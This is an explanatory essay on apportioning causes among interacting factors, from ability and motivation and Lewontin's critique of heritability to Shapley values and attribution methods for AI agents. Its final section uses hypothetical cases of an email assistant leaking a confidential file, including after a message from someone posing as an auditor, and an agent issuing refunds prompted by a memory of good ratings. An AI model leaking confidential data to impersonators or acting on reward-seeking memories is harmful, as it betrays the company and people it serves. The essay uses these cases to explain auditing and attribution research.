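The purpose sometimes determines the scale. An employer who pays for each account checked cares about the number of accounts, not its logarithm. On that scale, training adds more output for a motivated clerk in the example than for an unmotivated one. But the employer can't infer from this whether ability and motivation add or multiply to produce some hidden quality called performance.

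### What measurement error does

Unreliable measures make interactions harder to find. A score's reliability is the fraction of its variance that reflects real differences between people. Busemeyer and Jones show that when two scores are uncorrelated and expressed as distances from their means, the reliability of their product is the product of their reliabilities. Two tests with a reliability of 0.8 give a product with a reliability of 0.64. If one test's reliability is only 0.2, the product's falls to 0.16.

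The separate effects of ability and motivation shrink too, but not as much. If the interaction really accounts for 11 percent of the variance in performance, it will account for about 9 percent of the variance the two measures explain when both have a reliability of 0.8, and about 6 percent when both have a reliability of 0.5. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same shrunken figure.

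Van Iddekinge and colleagues had anticipated this and corrected for measurement error. The correction raised the interaction's average share only from 9.3 to 10.6 percent, so error alone probably doesn't explain why it was so small. When they later pooled the fully corrected correlations across all 69 analyses, a model that added ability and motivation explained 20.2 percent of the variance in performance, and including their interaction raised this to 20.4 percent. Interactions that go in opposite directions can cancel out in an average of this kind, but a strong interaction that holds in most jobs is unlikely.

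### What people expect of able and hard-working students

An experimenter who asks people to predict performance can describe workers or students who would never turn up in a real sample, including ones who make no effort at all. The predictions therefore test whether people believe ability and motivation add or multiply more sharply than office data can test whether they actually do, though those beliefs may be wrong.

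The method is called functional measurement, and Norman Anderson developed much of it. The experimenter describes people with every combination of ability and effort levels, asks for a judgement about each person, and plots the judgements on a graph with effort along the bottom and a line for each level of ability. If judges add the two factors, the lines are parallel, because extra effort raises the judgement by the same amount at every level of ability. If they multiply them, the lines fan out, because extra effort raises the judgement more when ability is higher.

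Judges may use a rating scale unevenly, so the earlier question of scale arises here too. Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, holds that measurement and theory have to be accepted or rejected together. A simple pattern such as parallel lines is then evidence both that people add and that their ratings are evenly spaced. That seems reasonable, since an uneven scale would normally spoil the pattern, but it isn't proof. The right kind of unevenness could turn a fan of lines into parallel ones, as taking logarithms does.

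In 1974 Anderson and Clifford Butzin found the fan-shaped pattern expected if ability and motivation multiply. Yates and colleagues later described the fan as "very slight indeed", although it was statistically significant. In their own version at the University of Michigan, 20 students predicted the grades of imaginary students with seven levels of ability and seven levels of effort. Each participant judged all 49 combinations twice.

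The lines were close to parallel, and only 4 of the 20 students gave predictions that fitted a spreading fan. The students also expected the most able people to earn a C or better with no effort. Yates and colleagues suspected that the students had not taken "no effort" literally, so they asked another 10 to imagine someone who did nothing but turn up for the required exams. They also told them to assume that the university admitted anyone who applied, so that the least able would have no aptitude for academic work. One of the 10 produced a fan, while the others still mostly added. Ramadhar Singh and colleagues studied the same kind of judgement in India and also found that people added.

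This is much stronger evidence of adding than a 91 percent share of variance. If the seven levels had stood for values from 1 to 7 and the students had multiplied them, the line for the highest ability would have been seven times as steep as the line for the lowest, so the lines would obviously not have been parallel.

Yates and colleagues attribute the result to what the students meant by ability. Several described it as something a person acquires, such as already knowing the material. Someone who knows the material can pass an exam without studying, so this kind of ability can make up for a lack of effort. If ability had meant the capacity to learn, effort should have helped abler people more, and a fan should have appeared. Yates and colleagues think the students were wrong to overlook differences in how easily people learn.

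The students' view makes sense for a single term, however. Much of what a student knows in September comes from effort in earlier years, so ability, measured as knowledge, partly reflects past motivation. Effort and the capacity to learn might well multiply over a whole education, even though accumulated knowledge and new effort add in any one term. The same is probably true of work, where an experienced clerk can get through a careless morning by relying on habits formed through years of effort.

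### Opportunity as a third factor

Besides ability and motivation, a job requires opportunity, which includes tools, time and access. Adding this third factor allows more rules for combining the factors to be distinguished. On McKillip's reading of Heider, motivation multiplies the sum of ability and environmental facility. If performance is plotted against ability, the lines for different levels of facility should then be parallel, while those for different levels of motivation should fan out. If opportunity is instead like the missing password, which no skill can replace, all three factors multiply and the lines should fan out for every pair of factors.

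People can apply rules of this complexity. Klitzner and Anderson (1977), in *Motivation×Expectancy×Value*, asked people to judge how much various games of chance were worth to someone. Each description gave the person's hunger, the chance of winning a sandwich and how much the person liked that sandwich, along with similar information about a drink. When plotted, the judgements formed fans and parallel lines where the theory predicted them, even though people had to combine six pieces of information for each judgement.

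Much less is known about how opportunity combines with ability and motivation in actual work. In the doctoral dissertation *Performance = ability x motivation*, Cerasoli discusses conditions that might strengthen or weaken the interaction between ability and motivation, including resources and support, and describes such conditions as untested.

Adding a third factor makes a product look even more like a sum, as long as everyone is well above zero on every factor. If ability, motivation and opportunity are each either 4 or 6 and performance is their product, the separate effects account for 96 percent of the variance and the three-way interaction for about a twentieth of 1 percent. If each is either present or absent and all three are necessary, only one combination in eight gives any result, yet the separate effects still account for 43 percent. Measurement error is also worse with three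 factors, since three measures with a reliability of 0.8 give a product with a reliability of about 0.51.

### Typical and maximum performance

How hard people try depends on whether they know someone is testing them. Psychologists distinguish between typical performance, or how people perform on ordinary days, and maximum performance, or how they perform for a short time when they know they should do their best. A clerk's error rate over a year is typical performance, and the same clerk's score on an hour-long bookkeeping test is closer to maximum performance.

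Suppose a test brings all four clerks in the earlier example up to a motivation of 6.

| Ability | Usual motivation | Ordinary day | Test day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

On an ordinary day, ability and motivation each account for 49 percent of the variance in output, but on the test day ability accounts for all of it. Motivation still affects output that day but, like a threat that every clerk faces, it explains none of the differences between clerks. The test is therefore a good way to find the ablest clerk, but it predicts poorly which clerk will get the most done in a year.

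Measuring the same people in both conditions could also help show whether ability and motivation multiply or add. If they multiply, the two clerks whose usual motivation is 4 would each achieve two-thirds of their maximum on an ordinary day, whatever their ability, whereas if they add, both would fall short of their maximum by the same number of accounts. This comparison does not require a score for motivation, but it still depends on how performance is counted and assumes that the test raises everyone's motivation to the same level.

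Greenwald (1964), in *Skill and Motivation as Separable Components of Performance*, used an experiment on learning music to illustrate a related idea, that skill and motivation can be isolated by measuring each in a separate situation. This went against the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that the components of performance combine before any behaviour occurs, so none of them can be measured alone. Hull's objection still partly applies to a test taken at full effort, because the test makes motivation nearly constant but still measures it together with ability.

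Van Iddekinge and colleagues expected the distinction to appear in their data, because training courses and laboratory tasks are closer to maximum performance than daily work is. Excluding the interaction, ability accounted for 83 percent of the explained variance in training and 71 percent in laboratory tasks, but only 50 percent on the job. This looks like good evidence that ability matters most when everyone is trying.

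However, the way researchers measured performance may explain much of the difference. Laboratory studies mostly used objective scores, while studies of jobs mostly used ratings by supervisors, who may give credit for visible effort. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues separated the effect of the measure from that of the setting, ability was more closely related to objective scores than to ratings, and the setting made no detectable difference. Motivation was more closely related to performance in the laboratory than elsewhere, though one would expect a weaker relationship there if everyone was trying equally hard.

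One likely reason is that the laboratory studies often measured people's reported effort on the task itself, while studies of jobs usually measured a general trait such as striving for achievement. Across all settings, measures of motivation for a particular task or time correlated with performance at 0.37, compared with 0.23 for general traits. So even the share attributed to motivation partly reflects how hard people tried on that occasion, which a deadline or a bonus can change without changing their character.

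## What plants grown at several altitudes show about dividing causes

Psychologists cannot put the same person into two situations at once, and if the person goes through one after the other, the first may change how they behave in the second. Botanists can avoid this problem with any plant that grows from cuttings. A cutting has the same genes as its parent plant, so a botanist can in effect grow one individual in several places in the same summer.

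The best-known experiments of this kind took place in California, where the botanist Harvey Monroe Hall began moving wild plants between contrasting environments in about 1921 (French 1989, *Jens Christian Clausen*). The botanists Gaston Bonnier and F. E. Clements had claimed that lowland plants turn into alpine ones when moved up a mountain, and that alpine plants turn into lowland ones when moved down. Hall's group concentrated its plants in three gardens: Stanford University, near sea level; Mather, at 4,500 feet; and Timberline, at 10,000 feet in the Sierra Nevada. After Hall died, the Danish geneticist Jens Clausen took over the project with David Keck and William Hiesey.

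*Experimental studies on the nature of species* (Clausen, Keck and Hiesey, 1940) reported the first results, which contradicted Bonnier and Clements. The transplants looked different in their new gardens, but lowland plants did not become alpine ones. A 1948 volume covered yarrow, a common wildflower. *Clausen, Keck, Hiesey* (2006), a blog post about the work, lists five places at different elevations where the yarrow came from, including San Gregorio and Big Horn Lake.

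Textbooks usually present the yarrow results as a single picture. The caption to one version, Macmillan's *The norm of reaction concept*, says it shows seven plants, with one cutting from each plant in each of the three gardens. The plant that grew tallest at sea level was also the tallest in the high garden but one of the shortest in the middle garden. The fourth plant was the tallest in the middle garden and the shortest in the high one. No plant was the tallest or the shortest in all three gardens. Carr (2014), in *Common Garden experiment with Yarrow (Achilea spp.)*, concludes that nobody could have predicted the heights in the upper two gardens from those at low elevation.

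The picture is slightly less decisive than it looks. It orders the plants by their height at sea level, so the other two rows would look disorderly even if every difference in height were due to chance differences in soil or slugs. With only one cutting of each plant in each garden, we can't tell a chance difference from a lasting peculiarity of the plant. The same problem arises when a child is observed only once in each situation. Fruit flies provide better evidence. In 1944 Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky measured how well larvae with different versions of one chromosome survived at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at every temperature, but most did well at some and badly at others, and their ranking often changed between temperatures.

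### Norms of reaction

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, and its phenotype is the set of traits it develops, such as height. A norm of reaction is a table or graph of the phenotypes that a genotype would develop in different environments. On a graph of height against altitude, each yarrow plant has its own line.

From the lines alone, we can tell what would happen if someone moved a plant or replaced it with another. As in the graphs of ability and effort, parallel lines mean that the two factors add. If the lines cross, the plants change rank. A person can also have a norm of reaction, with situations in place of gardens and behaviour in place of height. The if-then profiles of the children at summer camp were short norms of reaction.

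A study that covers only part of the range of altitudes can be badly misleading about the lines. Someone who had planted yarrow only at Stanford and Timberline would have found the same plant tallest in both gardens, and might well have called it a tall variety.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin used results like these to attack the common practice in human genetics of drawing causal conclusions from heritability. Heritability is the share of variance in a trait that goes with genetic differences between the members of a population. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that genes largely determine intelligence. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, replied that no share of variance could support that kind of conclusion. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, place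 the article in Lewontin's longer campaign against biological determinism, but most of its argument is statistical and would apply equally to plants.

Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar and the other does all the laying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings, because the two act together throughout his growth.

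Scientists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing up differences instead of heights. The analysis of variance, which Kelley borrowed as a model of everyday reasoning, starts from an equation like this:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one plant's height and μ is the average height of the whole population. G is the average for plants with the same genotype, and E is the average for plants in the same environment. GE is the interaction, and e is whatever remains, such as measurement error. The equation always balances because GE and e are defined as what the other terms leave over.

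Lewontin's first complaint was that we wanted to know what made the plant grow, but the equation describes how far it is from average. The equation also expresses the effect of the environment in inches of plant height, not in units of temperature or rainfall. A small environmental share could therefore mean either that the plants hardly respond to their surroundings or that their surroundings were nearly identical. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples also fail to separate an effect from a measurable factor, which makes it look too easy to get from one to the other.

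The more damaging complaint is that G, E and μ are all averages over a particular population. G depends on which environments the plants occupy, and E depends on which plants occupy those environments. If the mix of plants and environments changes, the shares change too, even if every norm of reaction stays the same.

### Two clerks, calm and under pressure

The same thing happens with conduct. Suppose Clerk 1 hides 10 of every 100 errors on calm days and 90 under pressure, while Clerk 2 hides 10 in both conditions. Each clerk's two rates are that clerk's norm of reaction.

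If half the days are calm, Clerk 1 averages 50 and Clerk 2 averages 10. The two clerks' average is 10 on calm days and 50 under pressure. Person, situation and their interaction each contribute a variance of 400, a third of the total of 1,200.

Now let pressure occur on a fraction q of the days. The clerks' averages differ by 80q, which puts the variance between persons at (40q)², or 1,600q². The variance between situations is 1,600q(1 − q), and the interaction has the same variance. Dividing the first figure by the sum of all three gives

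person's share = q / (2 − q)

| Days under pressure | Person | Situation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

A psychologist who visited in a quiet year would report that character hardly matters in this office, and one who visited in a bad year would report that it accounts for nearly everything, even though neither clerk had changed. With no pressure at all, both clerks would always hide 10 errors in 100, so there would be no variance to divide, but Clerk 1 would still be just as likely to give way if pressure came.

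The situation's share likewise depends on the mix of people. If pressure occurs on half the days but nine in ten clerks are like Clerk 1, the situation's share rises from 33 to 82 percent and the person's falls to 9 percent. No change of scale would remove the interaction either, because pressure affects one clerk but not the other.

Lewontin also warned against reading a factor's share of the variance as the amount that would disappear if the factor stopped varying. In the quiet year, with pressure on 10 percent of days, the total variance is 304. If a new manager removed all variation in circumstances by keeping the clerks under pressure every day, the variance would rise to 1,600, because the clerks would differ by 80 errors in 100 every day instead of one day in ten. If the manager kept every day calm instead, the variance would fall to zero. Both changes eliminate the same source of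 variance, and the manager could not predict either result from the percentages alone.

He allowed one exception, when the lines are parallel. Suppose Clerk 1 always hides 40 more errors than Clerk 2, and pressure adds 40 for both. Clerk 1 then hides 50 errors on calm days and 90 under pressure, while Clerk 2 hides 10 and 50. The effect of pressure is 40 in any sample, and so is the difference between the clerks. But the shares still depend on how many days are calm. The person's share is 50 percent if half the days are calm and 74 percent if a tenth of them are. So when effects are additive, we can apply the size of an effect found in one office to another office, but not its percentage share.

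As with ability and motivation at work, a small interaction does not prove that the effects are additive. If pressure occurs on 99 percent of days, the interaction between clerk and pressure in the original two-clerk example accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance, even though one clerk responds enormously to pressure and the other not at all.

### What a local share is good for

Several philosophers accept most of this but still think we can learn something about causes from a share of variance. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, argues that many causal claims in the special sciences also depend on the population, and that anyone who rejects heritability for this reason should reject those too. He relies on Kenneth Waters's 2007 distinction between *potential* difference makers, which would change the outcome if they varied, and *actual* ones, which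 vary in the population and produce differences there. Pressure is always a potential difference maker for Clerk 1, but it is not an actual one in a year without any pressure.

This seems right, within limits. "Why did these clerks differ last year?" is a sensible question, and in the bad year the answer is mostly that they are different people. Animal and plant breeders have long used a local share in this way, in the form of narrow-sense heritability, which counts only genetic effects that add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives it as the response to selection divided by how far the selected parents exceed the average. If a breeder picks parents 10 centimetres taller than average and the heritability is 0.4, the offspring should be about 4 centimetres taller than average. Lewontin accepted this use. It works as long as the next generation grows up in much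 the same conditions as the last, which breeders can usually ensure.

Outside a nursery, conditions change, sometimes because of what people have learned. In a commentary on Lewontin's article, Freese (2006) points out that a new treatment can lower the heritability of a disease by making its immediate biological causes matter less. The treatment can also raise heritability, because genes may affect the traits and social circumstances that determine who benefits fully from it.

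Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, explain more precisely what a local share measures. In their example, two genotypes grow in three environments. One reaches heights of 5, 10 and 15, and the other reaches 15, 20 and 25. Plotted against environment, the heights form parallel lines, and genotype accounts for 60 percent of the variance. Lu and Bourrat interpret this share as the effect of an intervention. If every plant had the same genotype, whichever one it was, the variance in height would fall by 60 percent.

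They then change the second genotype's heights to 27, 20 and 13, so that the lines cross. Genotype's share of the variance is now 50.3 percent, but no single intervention would reduce the variance by exactly that percentage. Giving every plant the first genotype would reduce it by 66 percent, and giving every plant the second would reduce it by 34 percent. The 50.3 percent is the average of these two reductions.

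Such an average can mean little, as the example of the two clerks shows. With pressure on half the days, the person's share was a third. The variance would fall by 100 percent if both clerks were like Clerk 2 and rise by 33 percent if both were like Clerk 1, which averages to a fall of a third. An employer who wants more uniform conduct has to hire one kind of clerk or the other, and would learn much more from the two separate figures.

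Shares become even harder to interpret when people with different dispositions end up in different situations. Lewontin imagined a case in which a gene affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the discrimination lowers income. The analysis would show only that income is heritable. *Heritability and indirect causation* (2003) replies that objections based on indirect effects rest on serious misconceptions about how behaviour geneticists work. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose counting variance as genetic whenever genetic differences initially caused it.

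That rule is consistent, but it seems to attribute employers' discrimination to the genes of the people they turn away. An equivalent rule for offices would attribute a timid clerk's silence entirely to the clerk's character, even if the manager bullies only timid clerks. Such a rule would be a poor guide to whose behaviour should change, though someone could defend it as an account of where the differences began.

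### Measuring a cause against an alternative

Robert Northcott, a philosopher of science, agrees with Lewontin about the analysis of variance but not about single cases. He had already criticised the method as a measure of causes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006). Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, proposes that the strength of a cause is the actual level of the effect minus the level it would have had under some alternative, with everything else held constant:

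strength = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

E is the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is the alternative and W is the background conditions. He illustrated this with made-up heights for three breeds of plant with three fertilisers.

| | Expensive fertiliser | Average fertiliser | Cheap fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified breed | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| Normal breed | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Old breed | 75 | 45 | 15 |

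If each combination is equally common, fertiliser accounts for about 97 percent of the variance and breed for 3 percent. Yet the new breed may still be the better use of a farmer's money. If the farmer can afford either to plant only the modified breed or to use the expensive fertiliser on 40 percent of the plants instead of a third, the new breed would raise the average height by 5 and the extra fertiliser by 3. If a bigger improvement in fertiliser were available, the ranking would reverse. Which cause is stronger therefore depends on the alternatives being compared.

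Northcott thinks the same method can apportion responsibility for a single plant's height. For the plant that reached 85, the expensive fertiliser added 30 compared with the average one, and the modified breed added 5 compared with the normal one. He suggests that people who say it is meaningless to ask how much each factor contributed are comparing each factor with its total absence. A plant with no genes or no environment would have no height, so on that comparison all 85 is attributed to each factor.

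Dividing the difference in height between the causes works for Northcott's plants because he chose an example in which the effects of the two factors add. The tall plant is 70 taller than a plant of the old breed on cheap fertiliser, which reaches 15. Fertiliser accounts for 60 of the difference and breed for 10, whichever the farmer changes first.

In the clerk example, by contrast, the strengths of the causes add up to more than the effect. When Clerk 1 hides 90 errors in 100 under pressure, the pressure has a strength of 80 compared with a calm day, and being Clerk 1 has a strength of 80 compared with being Clerk 2. Both numbers are correct and useful, but they total 160, while the whole difference from Clerk 2 on a calm day is only 80. If we try to divide that 80 by changing one thing at a time, the result depends on the order. If we start with Clerk 2 on a calm day and add pressure first,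 the number of hidden errors stays the same, so the whole 80 is attributed to the change of clerk. If we change the clerk first, the whole 80 is attributed to pressure. Northcott's formula works well for measuring how much difference a cause made, even when causes interact, but it doesn't divide the effect between them.

### Contributing and making a difference

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed to an effect from how much difference each cause made. His model for the first was Newtonian physics, where gravity and an electrical force may both act on the same particle. Each force has its own size and direction, and the two combine by a known rule, so a physicist can work out what each contributed to the particle's acceleration without looking at any other particle. A share of variance, by contrast, depends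 on the rest of the population.

Lewontin's example of a wall shows that how much someone contributed is a different question from how much difference he made. Suppose one bricklayer lays 600 of a wall's 1,000 bricks. He contributed 60 percent of the bricks, even if the foreman had another man ready to lay the same 600. In that case, his turning up made no difference to the wall. The man who mixed the mortar laid no bricks, but if nobody else could have mixed it, the wall would not have been built without him.

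To ask how much something contributed, we need a way to trace its part of the result in the individual case, such as a count of bricks or a rule for combining forces. Additive effects in a population are not enough. Northcott's tall plant has an extra 60 units of height from fertiliser and 10 from breed compared with the shortest plant, but its other 15 units belong to neither, and nobody could point out which 10 units came from breed.

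Some philosophers doubt that causes have degrees. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends the idea, partly because ordinary thought often relies on it, as when people ask which of two factories polluted a river more. The factories are like the two bricklayers, since an inspector could in principle measure what each one discharged. No such measurement exists for Clerk 1's hidden errors, because the pressure acted through the clerk's fear of it, much as the bricks held together through the mortar.

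We can still find out whether the pressure made a difference by asking whether Clerk 1 would have hidden this error on a calm day. The clerk's norm of reaction gives only a probability. If the figures hold generally and the errors are otherwise alike, at least 80 of 90 errors hidden under pressure would have come to light on a calm day. As many as 10 might have stayed hidden anyway, and the pressure made no difference to those, even if the clerk was frightened.

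## Dividing one AI decision among prompt, model and training data

When pressure and Clerk 1's character interacted, the credit each received depended on which one changed first. The standard solution in game theory, which researchers who study AI models often use, is to average the credit over every possible order.

Suppose a company uses an AI model to handle its email, and an outsider writes to ask for a confidential file. The assistant sends the file only if it is willing to, has access to the right folder (opportunity) and manages to find the file (skill). The chance of a leak is

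leak = willingness × opportunity × skill

At first the model's willingness is 0.2, and its chances of finding the file and of having access to it are each 0.5, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The company then installs a new version of the model, which is more willing (0.8) and always finds the file (1). The company also gives it access to every folder (1), so the overall chance rises to 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.80.

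One way to divide this rise of 0.75 is to start from the old arrangement and change each factor alone. Another is to start from the new arrangement and undo each change alone.

| Factor | Changed alone from the start | Undone alone from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Opportunity | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Skill | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.25 | 1.40 |

Changing each factor alone from the start gives effects that add up to only a third of the rise, while undoing each alone from the end gives effects that add up to nearly twice the rise. The totals differ because each factor has a larger effect when the other two are high, as they are at the end, than when they are low, as they are at the start.

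### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players achieves together. Three factors can change in six orders, and a factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six. The contributions for willingness are as follows.

| Already changed | Leak before and after | Contribution | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.15 | 2 |
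| Opportunity | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Skill | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Both | 0.20 → 0.80 | 0.60 | 2 |

The average is (2 × 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.60) / 6 = 0.35. Opportunity contributes 0.05 if it changes first, 0.20 after willingness, 0.10 after skill and 0.40 if it changes last, which averages to 0.20. Skill has the same value. The three values add up to the required total of 0.75.

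The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors that excludes factor i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the outcome once the factors in S have changed. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, and the sum runs over every such set.

The Shapley value doesn't show how much of the rise comes from interactions. The separate effects of willingness, opportunity and skill add up to 0.25, and interactions account for the other 0.50. Changing willingness and opportunity together raises the chance of a leak by 0.35, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between willingness and skill is also 0.15, and the one between opportunity and skill is 0.05. The remaining 0.15 appears only when all three change.

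The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the factors involved. Willingness therefore gets 0.35, made up of its own 0.15, half of each of its two pairwise interactions (0.075 each) and a third of the three-way interaction (0.05). Nothing in the assistant corresponds to this equal split. We could just as consistently attribute two-thirds of the rise to combinations of factors, without dividing that share among them.

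The interactions disappear on a logarithmic scale, as they did for the clerks whose output was ability times motivation. The chance of a leak rises 16-fold, which is four doublings. Willingness accounts for two of these, and opportunity and skill for one each. Willingness therefore contributes 50 percent of the logarithmic increase, and opportunity and skill contribute 25 percent each, regardless of the order in which the factors change.

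### What the axioms leave open

People who use Shapley values often justify them by a uniqueness theorem. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate a version that Peyton Young proved in 1985. It shows that only the Shapley value meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Invariance: a factor that contributes nothing gets nothing.
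- Symmetry: factors that contribute equally get equal shares.
- Contribution monotonicity: a factor's share depends only on what it adds to each set of other factors, and does not fall if those additions grow.

These conditions seem reasonable, but they only govern how to divide a total that someone has already chosen. If the company compares its new assistant with a different old one, whose willingness was 0.4, the rise is from 0.10 to 0.80. Every factor doubles, so each gets a third of the credit. The share for willingness falls from 47 percent to 33 percent, although the new assistant behaves exactly as before.

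The analyst must also choose a scale. Probability is suitable if the company wants to know how many files it will lose, and the logarithm is suitable if it wants to know the factor by which each change multiplied the risk. The two scales give similar shares in this example (47 and 50 percent for willingness), but with other numbers the shares could differ more.

Finally, the shares depend on what we count as one factor. If we merge opportunity and skill into a single factor for whether the assistant can send the file, much like Heider's "can", that factor rises from 0.25 to 1. The merged factor and willingness then get 0.375 each, whereas opportunity and skill together got 0.40 when counted separately. The difference is small, but it comes entirely from a decision about classification, like the one about the clerk's missing password.

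Averaging over orders is itself a choice. Suppose the company made the model more willing, then more skilled, and the administrator opened the folders last. In that order, the contributions were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, so opening the folders looks like the main cause. The 0.40 measures what the administrator's decision changed on the day, but it doesn't show that the model's willingness mattered little.

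### Three kinds of attribution

A real AI model does not come with numbers for willingness, opportunity and skill. Researchers can change its input, its internal parts or its training data, and they have developed a separate family of methods for each. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the three families use largely the same techniques:

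- Input attribution scores the parts of the text that the model received. This mostly concerns circumstance.
- Component attribution scores parts of the network, which is the web of simple calculating units that makes up the model. These parts may carry a disposition or a capacity.
- Training-data attribution scores the examples from which the model learned. It concerns where a disposition or capacity came from.

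In each family, researchers can remove something and see what changes. They can also calculate a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part, or fit a simple additive formula to the model's behaviour. All three families also have methods based on Shapley values. Calculating these values exactly takes a lot of computation because n items form 2ⁿ subsets. For 20 training documents, it would require training the model more than a million times, so researchers rely on approximations.

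Each kind of attribution, whether to the prompt, the model or the training data, holds the other two fixed and divides the whole output, so the three results aren't shares of a single total. If an assistant leaks information in response to an email, the email's sentences might account for all of the difference between that response and its response to a blank page. Parts of the network might account for all of the difference between the working model and one with those parts switched off. Together, the two attributions would account for 200 percent of the leak. We also can't simply assign a third share to the training data, because it influenced the leak by shaping the network.

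Comparing the effects of prompt and model directly would require testing each of several prompts on each of several models, as the botanists grew the same plants in several gardens. Zhang, Han and colleagues call for research on how the three kinds of attribution support or contradict one another, and on how patterns in the training data end up in particular parts of a network.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs designed so that people could trace the same piece of output to the prompt, the model and the training data. Most attribution methods are applied after training, to models that were not trained to be easy to analyse. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

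### Which part of the input mattered

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, such as a search engine or an email account. By the time it acts, its input may include instructions, messages, search results, stored memories and its own earlier reasoning. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay this history one item at a time and record how likely the model is at each stage to do what it eventually did. An item's score is the gain in log-probability when it appears:

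gain = log P(action, given the history up to this item) − log P(action, given the history before it)

In one example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, but the method traces the refund to a stored memory of good ratings for earlier refunds. In another, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The method gives its highest score to a message in which the user reports ignoring the assistant's earlier advice, buying an expensive laptop and ending up better off.

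The gains add up to the total change, but they depend on the order in which the assistant reads the text. Suppose the email assistant has a 1 percent chance of sending the file, and that chance doesn't change when it reads a note saying that auditors may see confidential files. A message from someone claiming to be an auditor then raises the chance to 50 percent. The message gets credit for the whole increase, even if the assistant would have refused without the note.

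Qian and colleagues then score individual sentences within the highest-scoring items. They measure how far the log-probability of the action falls when they remove a sentence and how much support the sentence provides alone, then add the two results. This resembles adding the two columns of the leak table. In a history of only two sentences, the method would rank them in the same order as their Shapley values, but in a longer history it skips all the intermediate combinations.

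The researchers tested their method on eight cases they had designed themselves, so it is unclear how well it would work on ordinary records. The method also does not clearly separate circumstance from character. The memory of earlier refunds is outside the network, but it records the agent's own past conduct. A clerk's habits are similarly hard to classify if they formed during years under a harsh manager.

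The answer also depends on what someone wants to know about the action. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks why the agent chose to cancel, the source is a rule in the airline's policy. If the auditor asks where the agent got the reservation number, the source is the customer's request. A single ranking of what mattered would mix the two. Their method therefore compares the action with a baseline that depends on the auditor's question. The baseline is an alternative that lacks only the feature the auditor asked about, such as going ahead without that particular number.

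Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,396 such questions. On the questions reserved for evaluation, their system found the right source 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for the best commercial model they tried. But a source counts as right if the visible record supports it. An agent could have the correct policy in its history, act in accordance with it and still have acted for some other reason. They say explicitly that they trace the record, not the model's internal computation.

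Removing text can also produce a message unlike anything in the model's training, so the response might reflect the unfamiliar input more than the importance of the missing words. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so it has a learned response to missing information. Madsen and colleagues use the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, a technique that moves gradually from the baseline to the actual word and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way. The mask seems a better baseline than a random word or a string of zeros, though it is only one possible comparison.

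### Features inside the network

To find out whether part of a network matters, researchers can run the model normally, then run it again with its internal activity disturbed but that part restored to its normal state. If this brings back the original answer, the part probably helped produce it. Each part needs a separate run. Among the alternatives, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradients cover every part at once but may miss the computations that have an effect, while methods that learn which parts to switch off need careful tuning and can be unstable.

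Steerling-8B has an exact division built into its last step. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In Steerling-8B, each logit is a sum:

logit = contributions of known concepts + contributions of unknown concepts + remainder

The developers labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to represent them separately. If a concept for business letters adds 2 to the logit of "attached", removing that contribution at the last step lowers the logit by exactly 2.

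As in Lewontin's equation, the sum balances by definition. It also covers only the last step. Each concept's activity depends on the whole prompt and the rest of the network, so the 2 already combines circumstance with disposition. A label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues mention that a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender, which would make the explanation misleading even though the number was right.

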